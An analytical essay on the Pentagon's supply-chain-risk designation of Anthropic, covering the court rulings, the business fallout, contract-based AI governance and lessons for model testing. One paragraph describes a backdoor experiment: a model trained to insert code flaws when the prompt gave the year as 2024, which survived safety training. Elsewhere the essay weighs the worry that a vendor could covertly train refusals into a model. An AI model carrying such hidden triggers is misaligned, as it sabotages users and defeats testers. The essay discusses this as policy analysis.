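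The Defense Department bypassed these channels, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment. Hegseth relied on two statutes that let officials exclude a supplier to protect government technology from sabotage.

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense authorization act for fiscal year 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
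| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Systems protected | Military national security systems | Information technology that any executive agency buys |
| Notice to the company | The statute does not require advance notice | Normally 30 days to respond, but an agency can act first in an urgent case |
| Less intrusive measures | Officials must find that none is reasonably available | Same |
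| Result for Anthropic | Judge Lin struck down the designation | The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion |

Neither statute allows an agency to bar contractors from dealing with a company outside their government work. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told the court that the designation did not cover contractors' use of Claude on non-Pentagon work. But Hegseth never withdrew his post, and several law firms advised defense contractors to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic.

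### The ruling in California

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. As Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, a company must take a challenge under the 2018 act directly to the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic brought its other claims in San Francisco, where Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation on March 26. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

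Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The government replied that refusing a contract term is a bargaining position, not speech, and that the Department would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without commenting publicly. It also pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, and that officials acted only after the company rejected the term. This argument has some force. Amodei's February 26 statement both refused the term and publicly criticized the government, so the timing alone cannot show which provoked the response.

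But Lin had other evidence, including Hegseth's post attacking Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and Michael's memo, in which he wrote that the risk had grown partly because the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Department had also accepted the two limits for two years without calling them a security risk. Lin declined to use the *Umbehr* test for contractors' speech, which is more lenient toward the government, because she reasoned that a ban across the whole government, combined with a boycott by private firms, was an exercise of sovereign power and not a customer's decision. She added that the government would have lost under that test too.

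Lin also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process. No company has a right to a federal contract, but each has a right to be considered for one on the same terms as others. The government had to hear from Anthropic before taking away that right and calling the company a danger to the country. The government answered that Anthropic could ask for reconsideration afterwards. Lin thought an earlier hearing would have mattered, because Michael's memo was based on a mistake. Michael feared that Anthropic could switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation, but Anthropic has no access to a model once the Department has installed it. The government later dropped the claim that Anthropic could do this.

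Lin read "adversary" in the statute to mean someone who might secretly sabotage a system, which does not describe a vendor that openly insists on a contract term. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He declared that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. Department rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the Department used one from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. The government said that a reorganization had given Michael's office this job and that any errors were harmless. The government did not defend the boycott and conceded that no statute authorized it.

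By the summer the government's case rested on the argument that Anthropic could secretly train its own moral judgments into a new version of Claude before delivering it. Anthropic responded by pointing to the Department's own tests. Before each new Claude model goes into military use, the Department and cloud companies test its security and give it prompts that resemble real tasks, without Anthropic's supervision. Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that these tests would miss sabotage.

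The government could have argued this point more strongly. In 2024 Anthropic's own researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior, and a tester who never set the year to 2024 could have missed it. The experiment shows that this kind of sabotage is possible, but not that Anthropic was more likely than any other vendor to attempt it.

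Lin ruled against Anthropic on its claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers, and on some claims against agencies that had taken no final action. She left the Department free to replace Claude through lawful means.

### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit had refused on April 8 to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 act while it considered the case. According to MeriTalk, the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military gets AI during a war. At the hearing on May 19, two of the three judges focused on how hard it is to know what a model will do. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". The third, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach"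 and saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic.

The judges split the same way on September 25 in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, held that the Department had "ample support" for finding that Claude posed a risk the act covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains that the majority considered it the Secretary's job to balance the risks of a new technology. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim because it thought the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not its speech, as stated in the headline of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

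The courts disagree partly because the two statutes differ, since a risk from "any person" is easier to show than one from an "adversary". The majority's view also has a practical basis, because the military cannot predict a model's behavior by reading its weights and so has to rely partly on the supplier's good faith. A supplier that objects to some lawful missions may have a motive to make its model refuse them.

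But this reasoning could apply to almost any software company that disagrees with the Pentagon. Anthropic made this objection on October 13, when it asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition says the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

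The petition was still pending on November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Unless it takes the case, the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude from its systems and from contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's sales to civilian agencies and its business with defense contractors outside their Pentagon work. The government appealed her March order to the Ninth Circuit, where both sides agreed to wait for the D.C. Circuit.

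### What the dispute cost

Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about the designation. One partner with a multimillion-dollar Anthropic contract switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

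Anthropic did not collapse as predicted. In the third quarter of 2026, it took in more than three times its revenue for all of 2025, and the government told Lin that its valuation had also risen. These figures suggest that Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon's direct business. They do not show that the threat was empty, because Lin had blocked the boycott and the government-wide ban within a month. Accounts differ on how much of the Pentagon's business Anthropic lost. The Clearinghouse writes that the Department canceled its contracts with Anthropic, but according to Lin's order, the government argued that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated.

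Civilian agencies had little part in the dispute but lost access to Claude, which they had been using. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi on the day of Trump's post. Within about a week, the Treasury, the State Department, Veterans Affairs and several other agencies had cut off Claude or begun to, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) was telling staff to look for alternatives. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency, which had tested Claude for dangerous nuclear knowledge since 2024, paused work it funded that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. It is unclear from Lin's order whether the stop-work orders covered the safety tests.

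The government soon wanted Anthropic's technology again. In April, after Anthropic announced Mythos, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. According to news reports cited in the case, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was already deploying the model. Anthropic signed the White House accord on September 29, four days after losing in the D.C. Circuit. By October, GSA had negotiated a new discount on Claude, and HHS was planning to award Anthropic a contract without competition.

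Other vendors mostly accepted the Pentagon's position. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the break. In a leaked memo to employees, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater". In May the Department reached agreements with eight companies, not including Anthropic, for its classified networks. Hegseth's January order required "any lawful use" language in the Department's AI contracts, so these agreements presumably contain it. GSA proposed a similar term for civilian purchases in March, a week after the break.

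The Pentagon got the contract language it wanted from much of the industry, but Anthropic, the company it had threatened, kept its two limits and gave up its place in the military market.

### Should contracts govern AI?

Procurement law specialist Jessica Tillipman and others argue that contracts are a poor way to govern AI because they lack public process and durability. The dispute illustrates both problems. Two men exchanged draft language by email on whether the military could use AI for mass surveillance of Americans, and the public learned of it through the press. A bill on the same subject would have needed votes in Congress. The contract limits also bound the military only as long as the Department tolerated them. In fall 2025, officials could reopen the question by demanding new terms, without a change in the law.

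The usual reply is that a buyer may choose its terms. Amodei is not an elected official, and Anthropic's limits were also a private company's rules for military policy. Hegseth argued that a supplier should not be able to veto an operation the law allows. Lin herself accepted that the Department could pick another vendor.

This reply settles who decides what the Pentagon buys, but it doesn't answer Tillipman's objection, because a contract term can be lawful and still be a bad substitute for a public rule. The objection also applies to testing. If CAISI and a developer privately agreed on how much hacking ability was too much, nobody outside could challenge the limit, and a later administration could drop it when the contract came up for renewal. An agency could make the limit easier to challenge by publishing its testing clause for comment, as GSA did with its AI clause in June, but only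 a statute would do much to keep a later administration from dropping it.

### Lessons for testing

Anthropic refused a demand even though the government threatened it with losses far larger than a $200 million contract. A developer with fast-growing private sales may therefore reject a condition it considers wrong, whatever the government offers. But this is weak evidence that developers would refuse testing. Anthropic has had a testing agreement with CAISI since 2024, which continued during the dispute. It also briefed senior officials on Mythos before releasing the model to anyone outside the company. Developers would be more likely to resist a demand to hand over model weights, or to let officials decide when to launch, as Anthropic resisted "all lawful uses".

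The Pentagon's ability to turn to other suppliers applies better to testing before release, but a developer that refused a test could still release its model if the Pentagon bought elsewhere. When the administration wanted to restrict access to Mythos in June, it used export controls rather than its purchasing power.

The rulings also indicate how an agency should treat a developer that refuses testing. Suppose the Labor Department required every chatbot vendor to accept tests by CAISI, and one developer refused and criticized the rule in a newspaper. Neither court's reasoning would prevent the department from buying from a competitor. But no statute would authorize it to tell its contractors to stop dealing with the developer. And if the secretary posted that the developer was being punished for its arrogance, the developer would have good evidence of retaliation.

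It is less clear whether the Defense Department could call a developer a supply chain risk for refusing a test. In one respect its case would be stronger than the one against Anthropic, because both statutes concern hidden functions in technology. A test is a way to look for such functions, whereas a limit on surveillance is written openly in the contract. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the Department could probably exclude a model it uses if the developer would not let anyone examine it. It would have much more trouble using either statute to demand access to a protein-design model it does not use, because that model is not part of its supply chain.

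Such a threat could also make voluntary testing worse. In his memo, Michael held it against Anthropic that its leadership had questioned how the military used Claude in an operation, although Anthropic later told the Department it had no objection. A developer that expects officials to treat questions as hostile may be slower to tell CAISI's testers that its new model sometimes ignores instructions. Testers depend on such information because 30 days is too short to find every fault in a model that its developer has studied for months.
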